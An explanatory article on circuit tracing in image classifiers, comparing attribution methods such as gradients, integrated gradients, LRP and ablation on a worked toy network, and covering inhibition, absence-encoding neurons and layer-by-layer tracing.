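# From neuron-to-neuron attribution to multi-layer circuits in vision networks

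## Neurons, connections and circuits in vision networks

Circuit tracing is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. To trace a circuit in an image model, a researcher starts with something the model does, such as recognising cars, and works out which internal units and connections produce that behaviour. Many methods can score a single connection, but combining the scores into an account that spans many layers, from the pixels to the prediction, is much harder, and researchers do not yet agree on how to do it.

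An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one number, called a logit, for each category. It predicts the category with the highest logit. The classifier computes the logits in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers that earlier layers produced (their activations) by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights through small adjustments over many images. Because programmers don't choose the weights, there is no documentation of what each one does.

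### What counts as a neuron

Convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs, preserve the layout of the image. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel applies its own small window of weights at every position of the layer below. The result is a map of activations, high wherever the channel's pattern occurs. For a channel $n$ at position $p$,

$$A_n(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_n + \sum_m \sum_{\delta} W_{m\to n}(\delta)\,A_m(p+\delta)\Big),$$

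where $m$ runs over the channels of the previous layer, $\delta$ over the positions inside the window, and $b_n$ is a constant. The connection between two channels is therefore a little grid of weights, one for each relative position.

Most circuit work treats a whole channel as one neuron because the same weights are used at every position, so a wheel detector on the left of the image is the same detector as on the right. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) adopts this convention, and *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives a justification for it. If the contributions of all positions add up to the model's output, then the total over one channel's positions is that channel's net effect on the prediction. This total can be near zero if the channel helps the prediction in one corner of the image and hurts it in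 another.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common model of this kind, works with 196 patches plus one extra vector, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image for the final classification. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between patches, while an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) processes each vector by itself. Neither component overwrites the vector. Both add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, write in essentially this form:

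$$r^{(\ell+1)} = r^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a_h^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)},$$

with $r^{(\ell)}$ the stream at layer $\ell$, $a_h^{(\ell)}$ the output of attention head $h$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ that of the MLP block. A neuron in a transformer is one hidden dimension. Inside an MLP block, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) pins this down as one row of the block's first weight matrix together with the matching column of the second. The row determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the column determines what the neuron then adds to the stream.

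Either design can be drawn as a graph, with units as nodes and an edge wherever one unit's output feeds another. In a plain convolutional network, edges run between neighbouring layers. In a transformer, the running sum lets every component reach all later ones, so a head in the second block has edges to the MLPs in every later block. A unit's predecessors are the earlier units whose output feeds it, directly or through others. A path is a chain of edges, normally from input to output. A circuit is a subset of units and edges proposed as responsible for a particular behaviour.

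### The car detector of InceptionV1

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a channel that responds to cars in mixed4c, one of the network's middle-to-late layers. The three channels in the preceding layer, mixed4b, with the largest weights into this car detector respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. The weights are arranged so that windows near the top of the detector's receptive field and wheels near the bottom raise its activation.

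The other half of the mechanism is inhibition. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* that the same features in the opposite positions lower the detector's activation, so wheels on top and windows underneath count as evidence against a car. A scattered heap of wheels and windows should therefore produce a weak response, even though every part of a car is present, because the positive and negative terms offset each other. Summarizing each connection with a single number can hide this structure, since the grid from the wheel channel to the car channel holds both positive and negative weights, and little about either can be recovered from their sum.

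Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car signal in the next layer over several neurons that mainly detect other things, mostly dogs, rather than building a better car detector. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, because later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. The car signal is therefore easy to follow towards the output for one layer, but much harder to follow after that.

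### Reading weights by hand

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the method behind these findings as understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. Olah says neither step is easy. To understand a neuron, the researchers generated images that activate it as strongly as possible, collected the real photographs that activate it most, and sometimes drew synthetic stimuli to test it. Once they had a description of two connected neurons, they could interpret the weights between them. For instance, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5×5 grid with strong positive values arranged along a curve. Many of InceptionV1's connections pass through an intermediate bottleneck, so the team simplified them by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU in between.

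*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a network whose weights researchers set by hand, following the algorithm they had found in the original network's curve detectors. The artificial curve neurons approximate the original ones across a range of curvatures and orientations. Few explanations of any neural network have passed such a demanding test, though this one covers an early stage of vision, where the features are simple and come in regular families.

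This work took thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons. The online journal Distill, which published it as a series of short articles, described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as a large number but still within reach of a group effort. The number of connections grows faster than the number of neurons. Mixed4b and mixed4c have 512 channels each, so there are about 262,000 pairs between those two layers alone, each with its own weights. Kwon and colleagues call manual analysis impractical for large models. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* and present an automatic method that recovers all the units of the original car circuit.

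One obstacle that more labour would not remove is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated features. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that all three share. They note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

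Large weights can also be a poor guide to what matters for the output. Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each made from two kinds of object. They then used weight magnitude to identify the circuit for one of the two kinds and disabled its neurons. Classification hardly changed, just as when they disabled random neurons. This is one experiment on the last three layers of one model, but it is evidence against the assumption that large weights alone identify the circuit. Transformers add another difficulty because they have no fixed weights between patches. Instead, an attention head computes how much one patch draws on another separately for each image.

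### Why scored pairs do not add up to a circuit

Later methods therefore look at what the network does on actual images. An attribution score is a number that represents how much one unit contributed to another unit's activation or to the output. Ablation is more direct. It replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value and measures what changes. Both methods can rank a neuron's predecessors before anyone understands them, and can run overnight on thousands of neuron pairs.

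If a researcher scores every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers and joins the strongest pairs end to end, the result may not be a circuit, because a list of strong pairs doesn't show whether they are ever strong on the same image. For example, a headlight detector might score high as a predecessor of the polysemantic neuron above on photographs of cars, and that neuron might score high as a predecessor of a later cat unit on photographs of cats. Joining these pairs makes a path from headlights to cats that may not carry a signal on any image.

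Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, studied sparse features from separately trained models that imitate a vision transformer's MLP blocks. These features are not neurons, but the same problem applies to them. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they ranked the upstream features and replaced the activations of the top ten with their averages. In CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, ranking by raw connection weight lowered accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48. Multiplying each weight by how often the two features were active together gave a ranking that lowered it to 0.22. Ranking by co-activation alone did about as poorly as ranking by weight alone (0.50). The combined ranking had a smaller advantage in DINO, a model trained without labels, where accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67 with raw weights and to 0.62 with the combined ranking. Large weights between features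 that are seldom active together are evidently common enough to mislead circuit tracing based on weights alone, though how badly depends on the model.

A neuron may also raise a later unit's activation along one route and lower it by the same amount along another. Its overall score is then close to zero, so it is left off the list of high-scoring neurons even though both routes affect the unit.

The clearest evidence on whether the chain reaches the output comes from outside image classification. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a recurrent model of the fruit fly's motion vision with 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to intervene on each one and measure its true effect rather than approximate it. It then tested how many of the top-ranked classes had to be kept, with all others set to zero, for the model to reproduce its own behaviour on at least six of eight test clips.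 Even when the classes were ranked by their true effects, the median was 320, more than half of the total, so knowing exactly what each one does alone was not enough to find a small set that works together.

In a gentler intervention, Dhawan let each removed connection keep delivering its average current for the same clip. A step-by-step search now found sets with a median of 4.5 connections that passed the test in 16 of 20 cases. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from a light-sensitive input cell to the part of the model that reads out the motion, so the other 13 could not have carried the signal. They passed because the averages leaked information about the clip. A fly model with feedback loops differs from an image classifier in many ways, but this failure doesn't seem peculiar to flies. Any tracing method that collects strong connections without checking that they join up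 can fail in the same way.

These sets lacked faithfulness, which is how well a model keeps its behaviour when its computation is restricted to the circuit. Dhawan's second experiment shows that a circuit can pass a faithfulness test without being faithful if the replacement values carry the answer.

### The choices in tracing a circuit

Tracing a circuit requires choosing a target, a kind of unit, a score, a tracing rule and a test, and published methods differ on all five.

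The target may be a class logit, a neuron of interest or a visual concept, and a set of images defines it. Rajaram and colleagues traced the car circuit on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. Kwon and colleagues can start from a single image, taking the neurons whose activation on it ranks in the top 1 per cent across all samples and tracing forward from each one. Using many varied cars brings out the features they share, whereas a circuit traced from one photograph may be for something else in the image, such as the sky behind the car.

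The units in a circuit range from whole attention heads to single neurons and learned features. Coarse units keep the graph small but combine many functions. Żukowska and colleagues argue for selecting edges rather than nodes, because a list of important neurons shows which information is present but not how it travels. Cutting an edge also preserves a polysemantic neuron's other functions, whereas ablating the neuron removes them all.

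Options for the score include the raw weight, a value calculated from gradients and activations, and the measured effect of an ablation. The tracing rule then turns the scores into a graph. It might keep a fixed number of neurons per layer (Rajaram and colleagues used five for the car), keep every connection above a threshold, or start from the complete graph and delete edges one at a time as long as the model's behaviour is preserved.

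The choice of test depends on what "circuit" means. Żukowska and colleagues require that the model still performs its task when only the circuit's edges carry the original signal. Rajaram and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a circuit is a subgraph that builds an intermediate representation which later affects the output. They therefore disable the circuit and check that the concept disappears from the predictions. A set of neurons can pass the second test and fail the first, because a model may need its wheel detector to recognise a car but be unable to recognise one with that detector alone.

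## Scoring how much one neuron drives another

Researchers score the connection between two neurons in five main ways: by its raw weight, activation times gradient, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or ablation. These can rank the same predecessors differently, and a network small enough to work through by hand makes the reasons easy to see. It has two inputs, $p = q = 1$, three neurons in the middle layer and a single neuron $t$ above them:

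$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p - q) = 1,\qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + 2q) = 3,\qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(2p) = 2,$$

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1.5c) = 2.$$

Inside $t$, neuron $a$ adds 2 to the sum, $b$ adds 3 and $c$ subtracts 3.

### Raw weights

The raw weight is the number by which $t$ multiplies a predecessor's activation: 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and −1.5 for $c$. This measure ranks $a$ first. It takes almost no compute, since it requires no images and no runs of the network. In a convolutional network, the researcher must reduce the grid of weights between two channels to one number, for example by taking its largest entry.

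Raw weights don't reflect how active the predecessor is. Neuron $b$ has half the weight of $a$ but three times the activation, so it adds more to $t$. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary. If we halve the weights going into $a$ and double the weight coming out, $a$ becomes 0.5, its weight into $t$ becomes 4, and $t$ is still 2. The network's output is the same for every input, but the connection from $a$ now looks twice as strong.

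### Activation times gradient

The gradient of $t$ with respect to a predecessor is the rate at which $t$ changes when that predecessor's activation changes slightly and its neighbours stay fixed. Multiplying it by the activation gives a score for a predecessor $m$ of a neuron $n$:

$$s_{m\to n} = A_m\,\frac{\partial A_n}{\partial A_m}.$$

In the example, $a$ scores $1 \times 2 = +2$, $b$ scores $3 \times 1 = +3$ and $c$ scores $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. These scores add up to 2, $t$'s activation. The scores of all of $t$'s predecessors on one image come from one backward pass from $t$, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. Scoring every pair between two layers of 512 channels therefore takes 512 backward passes per image.

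Rajaram and colleagues built their 2024 method on this product. They compared it with ranking neurons by activation alone, using InceptionV1 fine-tuned on composite pictures. They ran both methods on 25 images per concept and disabled the neurons each one selected. Disabling the most active neurons lowered accuracy on classes containing the concept, but disabling the neurons from the gradient-based circuit lowered it much further. The two methods selected few of the same neurons. Evidently some neurons respond strongly to the images without having much effect on the prediction.

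The gradient can miss large effects because it describes only very small changes. Suppose $c$ were 4 while $a$ and $b$ stayed the same. The sum inside $t$ would be $2 + 3 - 6 = -1$, so $t$ would be 0, and a slight change in any predecessor would leave it at 0. All three scores would be zero, even though $c$ alone keeps $t$ at 0 and $t$ would rise to 5 without it. Gradients measured at a single point can also be noisy.

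### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for attributing predictions to pixels, average the gradient over a range of activations instead of measuring it at one point. The range is a straight line from a baseline $A'$ to the actual activations $A$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{m\to n} = (A_m - A'_m)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_n}{\partial A_m}\Big(A' + \alpha\,(A - A')\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

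The method has additive completeness, meaning the contributions sum exactly to the target's activation minus its value at the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the example again gives +2, +3 and −3, because $t$ becomes active as soon as the line leaves zero and its gradient stays constant from there.

The two methods give different results when the neuron has a constant term. If $t$ also subtracted 1 before its ReLU, its activation would be 1. Activation times gradient would still give contributions of +2, +3 and −3, which sum to 2, twice the activation they should add up to. Along the line from zero, $t$ is off for the first half and on for the second, so averaging halves every gradient. The contributions become +1, +1.5 and −1.5, which sum to 1, matching the activation.

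A computer approximates the integral in steps, and each step needs its own backward pass. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* uses ten steps to score the channels of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier, against its highest logit, so its scores take about ten times as much computation as activation times gradient. The formula works equally well when the target is a neuron instead of a logit.

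Contributions can satisfy completeness and still mislead if the baseline is badly chosen. When $c$ is 4, $t$ stays at 0 along the whole line from the zero baseline, so every contribution is zero. The sum is still correct because $t$ is 0 at both ends. If the baseline sets only $c$ to zero and keeps $a$ and $b$ at their actual values, $c$ receives −5, the full amount by which it suppresses $t$.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

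Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with a quantity called relevance at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule. Each input $i$ of a neuron $j$ receives a share of $j$'s relevance in proportion to what it added to $j$'s sum:

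$$z_{ij} = A_i w_{ij},\qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij},\qquad R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass.

Starting from $t$ with a relevance of 2, the rule assigns +2 to $a$, +3 to $b$ and −3 to $c$. These scores match those from activation times gradient because, as Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) note in *PURE*, that product amounts to a simple variant of LRP in networks with ReLU.

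The shares can exceed 100 per cent. Neuron $b$ receives one and a half times the relevance that $t$ had, and $c$ receives minus one and a half times. The shares grow very large when the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If $c$ is 3.3, the sum inside $t$ is only 0.05, and the shares are 40, 60 and −99 times the relevance of $t$. Shares this large greatly magnify small errors in the relevance arriving from above, which is one reason practitioners use modified rules. One such rule ignores the negative terms and divides the relevance among the positive ones. In the original example, $a$ then receives 0.8, $b$ receives 1.2 and $c$ receives nothing.

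Both rules conserve relevance exactly, yet $c$ is as important as $b$ under one and irrelevant under the other. It is therefore hard to interpret a published LRP score without knowing which rule produced it.

### Zero ablation

Ablation removes a predecessor and measures how $t$ changes. Setting $a$ to zero lowers $t$ from 2 to 0. Setting $b$ to zero also lowers $t$ to 0, since the sum becomes −1 and the ReLU sets negative sums to 0. Setting $c$ to zero raises $t$ to 5.

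The Neuron Sensitivity Score of Kwon and colleagues turns this into a measure of connection strength. With $A_n^{(m=0)}$ for the activation of $n$ after setting $m$ to zero,

$$\tilde S_{m\to n} = \max\big(0,\; A_n - A_n^{(m=0)}\big),\qquad S_{m\to n} = \frac{\tilde S_{m\to n}}{\sum \tilde S}.$$

The maximum discards every connection whose removal raises the target, because Kwon and colleagues want only positive relationships. They trace forwards, so they fix one source and score all the neurons in the next layer. If we instead use the score to compare the predecessors of $t$, the clipped values are 2, 2 and 0, which normalise to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the scores no longer show neuron $c$'s effect.

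Each ablation requires recomputing the next layer once and shows the effect on every neuron in it. For two layers of 512 channels, this takes 512 recomputations per image, the same as the number of backward passes needed to compute the gradients.

Removing neurons one at a time misses how they interact. The three separate removals lower $t$ by 2, lower it by 2 and raise it by 3, which adds up to a fall of 1, but removing all three neurons together lowers $t$ by 2. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and call their score a first-order approximation. Testing every combination of neurons would be more thorough. Three neurons have eight combinations, and from these one can calculate each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages its effect over all the orders in which the neurons could be switched on. The values are 1.67 for $a$, 2.17 for $b$ and −1.83 for $c$, and they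 add up to 2, which matches the fall from removing all three. But the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, so a layer of 512 channels has $2^{512}$, too many to test.

### Why the scores disagree

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Activation times gradient | +2 | +3 | −3 | 2 | one backward pass per target |
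| Integrated gradients from zero | +2 | +3 | −3 | 2 | one backward pass per step and target |
| LRP, basic rule | +2 | +3 | −3 | 2 | about one backward pass per target |
| LRP, positive terms only | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | about one backward pass per target |
| Zero ablation (fall in $t$) | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 | one recomputed layer per source |
| Neuron Sensitivity Score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | one recomputed layer per source |

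The weight measures how much a predecessor could affect $t$ per unit of activation, whether or not the predecessor is active. Activation times gradient measures its effect on this image, assuming $t$ responds linearly. Ablation accounts for the ReLU, so $b$ scores 2 instead of 3 because $t$'s output cannot fall below zero. All three scores are correct, but for $b$, +3 is more useful for explaining how $t$'s sum came about, and 2 is more useful for predicting the result of deleting $b$.

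Kwon and colleagues compared their score with the gradient-based method of Rajaram and colleagues in the last block of ResNet-50, removing and inserting connections starting with the highest-ranked. The gradient method's curves were slightly steeper, which suggests it ranked influential connections higher, but their own method produced the larger overall drop in performance. The two methods select their circuits differently, so the comparison can't show which score is better. They also found that a neuron can depend heavily on a predecessor that responds to unrelated images, so they added a second filter based on shared images.

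### Reducing a channel to one number

In a convolutional network, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $t$ would each be a channel with hundreds or thousands of positions. A score for a pair of channels has to combine all the positions in both the target and the predecessor.

For the target, Rajaram and colleagues take the gradient of the square root of its summed squared activations over all positions. Compared with the simplest choice, the gradient of a plain sum, this gives more weight to positions where the target is already active. If the target has activations of 3 and 4 at two positions, a small change at the first is weighted by 0.6 and the same change at the second by 0.8, while a plain sum weights both by 1.

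For the predecessor, the usual choice is again a sum. Achtibat and colleagues add up the relevance that passes from every position $y$ of the upper channel $n$ to every position $x$ of the lower channel $m$:

$$R_{m\leftarrow n} = \sum_x \sum_y R_{(x,m)\leftarrow(y,n)}.$$

The sum discards location, and contributions with opposite signs cancel. If wheels below the windows contribute +4 to InceptionV1's car detector and wheels above them contribute −4, the wheel channel scores zero.

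How often this happens depends on the layer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* scored ResNet-50's channels on the 50,000 labelled photographs in ImageNet's validation set, adding up positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers the two totals were highly correlated, so a channel that did much to support the prediction usually did much to oppose it elsewhere in the image. The correlation weakened steadily towards the output. The paper suggests that early features such as edges and textures occur together across an image, and that contributions of both signs help to remove this redundancy. Net scores are therefore least informative in the early layers. The targets in this experiment were logits, and the pattern might differ between neighbouring channels, but keeping two totals instead of one is an easy precaution in either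 case.

Ablating a whole channel does not avoid the problem, because it removes the helpful and harmful positions together. Kwon and colleagues' formula for the Neuron Sensitivity Score also does not specify whether to clip before or after summing over positions. If the ablation lowers the target by 4 at one position and raises it by 4 at another, clipping first gives 4 and summing first gives 0.

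### Inhibitory predecessors

Clipping is the most obvious way to lose an inhibitory neuron such as $c$, but ranking neurons by signed score can also lose it. Rajaram and colleagues keep the sign of their scores and select the neurons with the highest totals. A neuron with a score of −3 comes last in that ranking, behind neurons that have no effect. A circuit of only $a$ and $b$ would predict an activation of 5 for $t$ instead of 2.

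*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies images that strongly excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. Without its negative weights, the feature would respond to these images by mistake. The paper also connects inhibition with superposition. When two features share a neuron, for example, a later unit that should respond to only one of them can use negative weights to cancel its response to the other. These weights correct for interference and may have no simple meaning, which makes inhibition harder to explain than excitation.

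### Neurons activated by absent concepts

All of the scores miss one kind of inhibition on the images where it matters most. Suppose an image lacks whatever $c$ responds to, so that $c$ is 0 and $t$ rises to 5. Activation times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients from zero all give $c$ a score of zero. Ablating $c$ changes nothing because it is already 0. Yet $t$ is 3 higher than it would be with $c$ at 2, so $t$ responds strongly partly because something is missing from the image.

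*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of such neurons. Under its definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires an inhibitory connection and a source of positive activation for it to reduce, such as another concept or a constant term. In the example, $c$ provides the inhibition, and $a$ and $b$ provide the positive activation.

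To find these connections, Hesse and colleagues compute a neuron's or class's attributions on images from other classes, where the missing concept does occur, and look for negative scores. They also search for the image patches that give a neuron its lowest values before the ReLU. Changing the baseline would also work in the small network. If $c$ is 2 on average, replacing its current value of 0 with this average lowers $t$ from 5 to 2. The contribution of $c$ is therefore 3 under mean ablation, but 0 under zero ablation.

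Their main experiment used three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet-50, and the transformer ViT-B/16. For each neuron in the final layer before classification, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner. They chose the patch either at random or from those that activated the neuron least. In VGG19 the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least activating patch. In ResNet-50 the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. In ViT-B/16 the drop was smaller, from −0.18 with a random patch to −0.24 with a least activating patch.

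The effect was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers selected the patches for their low activations. The experiment shows that the suppression also occurs on images where the neuron is otherwise highly active.

In several channels that Hesse and colleagues examined by eye, the missing concept belonged to a closely related class. One channel responded to features of Border Collies and was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. The researchers chose three patches by hand for each illustration. The full sets of eight patches were less uniform, so a channel can encode the absence of several concepts at once.

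Hesse and colleagues repeated the patch test at four depths of ResNet-50. In the first stage, the least activating patches lowered the average activation to 0.02, compared with 0.07 for random patches, and in the last stage to 0.03, compared with 0.16. The difference was proportionally much smaller in the second stage (0.38 against 0.45) and the third (0.18 against 0.24). They suggest that missing low-level patterns are informative early on, that the middle layers mostly assemble features from what is present, and that the absence of complete features matters again near the output. They measured each block before the network added its skip connection, which carries earlier activations forward unchanged, so the effect on the input to later layers could be larger.

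The influence on predictions is harder to isolate. The researchers took images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the channel that mattered most to each prediction and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. The prediction changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But a patch showing a Leonberger can suppress a Border Collie channel and also add direct evidence for a Leonberger. When the patches could only lower activations, the prediction changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.5 per cent for random patches. Inhibition has an effect, but most of the 84 per cent came from the evidence the patches added.

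Ignoring absences can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign example contained a colourful patch and no malignant example did. When they reversed this pattern for the test, accuracy was 2 per cent. Accuracy rose to 41 per cent when they penalised the network during training for using the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, and to 59 per cent when they also penalised it for using the missing patch as evidence of a malignant one.

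The study does not trace how absences pass through a multi-layer circuit, and it leaves a full mechanistic account open. Its construction does show that a neuron can encode an absence even if every neuron in the layer below encodes only things that are present. Someone tracing a circuit who finds an absence encoded at one layer therefore can't assume that the layer below encodes one too.

### Conditioning relevance on a chosen neuron

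Connections can also cancel further back. In the example, LRP carries the relevance of $t$ down to the inputs and assigns 2 to $p$ and 0 to $q$. The score of 0 makes $q$ look irrelevant, even though it affects both $a$ and $b$.

Concept Relevance Propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues introduced, separates these effects by letting relevance through only at chosen neurons. If $\theta$ is the set of neurons chosen in a layer, the rule becomes

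$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(\theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\mathbf{1}[\,j\in\theta\,]\,R_j,$$

where the factor $\mathbf{1}[\,j\in\theta\,]$ is 1 for a chosen neuron and 0 for any other. Conditioning on $a$ gives +4 to $p$ and −2 to $q$. Conditioning on $b$ gives +1 to $p$ and +2 to $q$, and conditioning on $c$ gives −3 to $p$. The input $q$ therefore lowers $t$ through $a$ and raises it by the same amount through $b$. In a convolutional network the method selects whole channels and leaves their positions free. Each condition takes about one backward pass.

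One can find what a channel depends on by applying the rule to it and adding up the relevance that reaches each channel below. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a channel in VGG-16 that responds to animals on branches, using a photograph labelled "bee eater", a colourful bird. The lower channels that received relevance responded to horizontal wood, brown knobbly textures, colourful feathers and colourful threads. Because the relevance started at the "bee eater" logit, these links describe how the channel supports that class. At a single position the starting point changes only the scale and sign of the scores, but over a whole channel it also determines which positions count.

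Four other channels all respond to buttons and keys, but the network uses them differently. On images of remote controls, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On images of laptops, these roles were nearly reversed. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Someone comparing only the channels' activations might have merged all four into one concept.

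The same paper reports a user study in which 25 participants per explanation method judged whether a classifier was relying on a black border around the image. Those who saw conditional relevance maps with example images recognised the reliance in 89.1 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent. With integrated gradients, the figures were 53.7 and 49.7 per cent, close to chance. The study supports conditional relevance explanations as a tool for people, but it does not test whether the individual connections are correct.

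*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method to a convolutional network that makes a prediction for each cell type from a genetic sequence. Masking all but one unit in a layer shows which bases in the sequence contribute to a prediction through that unit, and the researchers can compare the result across cell types. Kwon and colleagues object that the method concentrates on relevance between neighbouring layers, which limits what it can show about a whole circuit.

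### Splitting a neuron by its predecessors

Every score so far gives a polysemantic neuron one list of predecessors per image, and averaging those lists over many images mixes the neuron's meanings. Dreyer and colleagues use the variation between images to separate them. They assume that each meaning has its own circuit and that these circuits happen to share a neuron.

In the small network, for example, inputs of $p = 0$ and $q = -1$ set neuron $a$ to 1 and both $b$ and $c$ to 0. The activation of $t$ is still 2, but its predecessors now score (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 3, −3).

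PURE takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and computes activation times gradient for every neuron in the layer below, which gives one list of scores per image. It then groups similar lists with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. Each centre becomes a "virtual neuron", and PURE assigns a new image to the centre closest to its list of scores. PURE split one ResNet-50 channel into virtual neurons for printed letters and orcas, and another into virtual neurons for badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Grouping the images also reduces the risk of joining neurons in the layer below that are never active together, such as a headlight detector and a cat detector.

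Dreyer and colleagues split the neurons of the penultimate layer in ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops looked. Crops within PURE's groups were more alike, and the groups more distinct from each other, than when the crops were grouped by the layer's activations. This held for all three networks and for two to five groups. PURE did nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a separate vision model. Activations did worse partly because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations differed depending on whether the scene contained a boat or an aeroplane.

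In ResNet-50, splitting neurons in two greatly improved CLIP's measure for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, and many of the others seem to have only one meaning. The number of groups is fixed in advance, so a neuron with three meanings does not separate cleanly into two. When many of the 100 images come from one class, PURE sometimes groups them by class rather than by meaning.

Scores based on CLIP can be misleading. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that keeps them together scores worse, even though it may describe the neuron better. Dreyer and colleagues also looked only one layer down and did not disable a virtual neuron's predecessors to check that its meaning disappeared. They list clustering on full circuits as future work. Much of the later work on polysemantic neurons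 has instead replaced the neurons with learned features.

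## Tracing connections layer by layer

The usual way to build a circuit from scored connections is to repeat the scoring one layer at a time:

1. Choose a start unit, such as a class logit or a neuron of interest.
2. Score its neighbours in the adjacent layer.
3. Keep the neighbours whose scores pass a threshold, and record an edge to each.
4. Make these neighbours the new frontier (the units still to be expanded), merging any that appear twice.
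5. Go back to step 2 until the trace reaches the last layer or no neighbour passes the threshold.

Tracing a circuit layer by layer can give the wrong output even when every score is correct, as the small network from the previous section shows with inputs $p = q = 1$. Suppose we start from $t$, score its predecessors by activation times gradient, and keep the two with the largest absolute scores, $b$ (+3) and $c$ (−3). The predecessors of $b$ are $p$ and $q$, and the only predecessor of $c$ is $p$. We merge the two copies of $p$ and stop, because we have reached the inputs. If we now run the network on these edges alone, $t$ is 0 instead of 2, because the contribution from $a$ is missing. If we instead keep the two highest signed scores, we get $a$ and $b$, and $t$ is 5.

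Merging limits the size of the trace. If each unit keeps five predecessors, a trace without merging has 625 entries four steps back, more than the 512 channels in a typical layer. But a merged unit has a single list of predecessors, whichever route led to it. A polysemantic neuron reached through a cat unit can therefore add its car predecessors to the trace, unless the researcher scores every edge on the same images.

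### Forwards or backwards

If the trace runs backwards from a logit, every unit in the circuit has a route to the prediction. Backward tracing is also common in language models. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one version, information flow routes, which scores each of a node's inputs by how closely it resembles their total. The survey reports that this is roughly 100 times faster than ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges by intervening on them.

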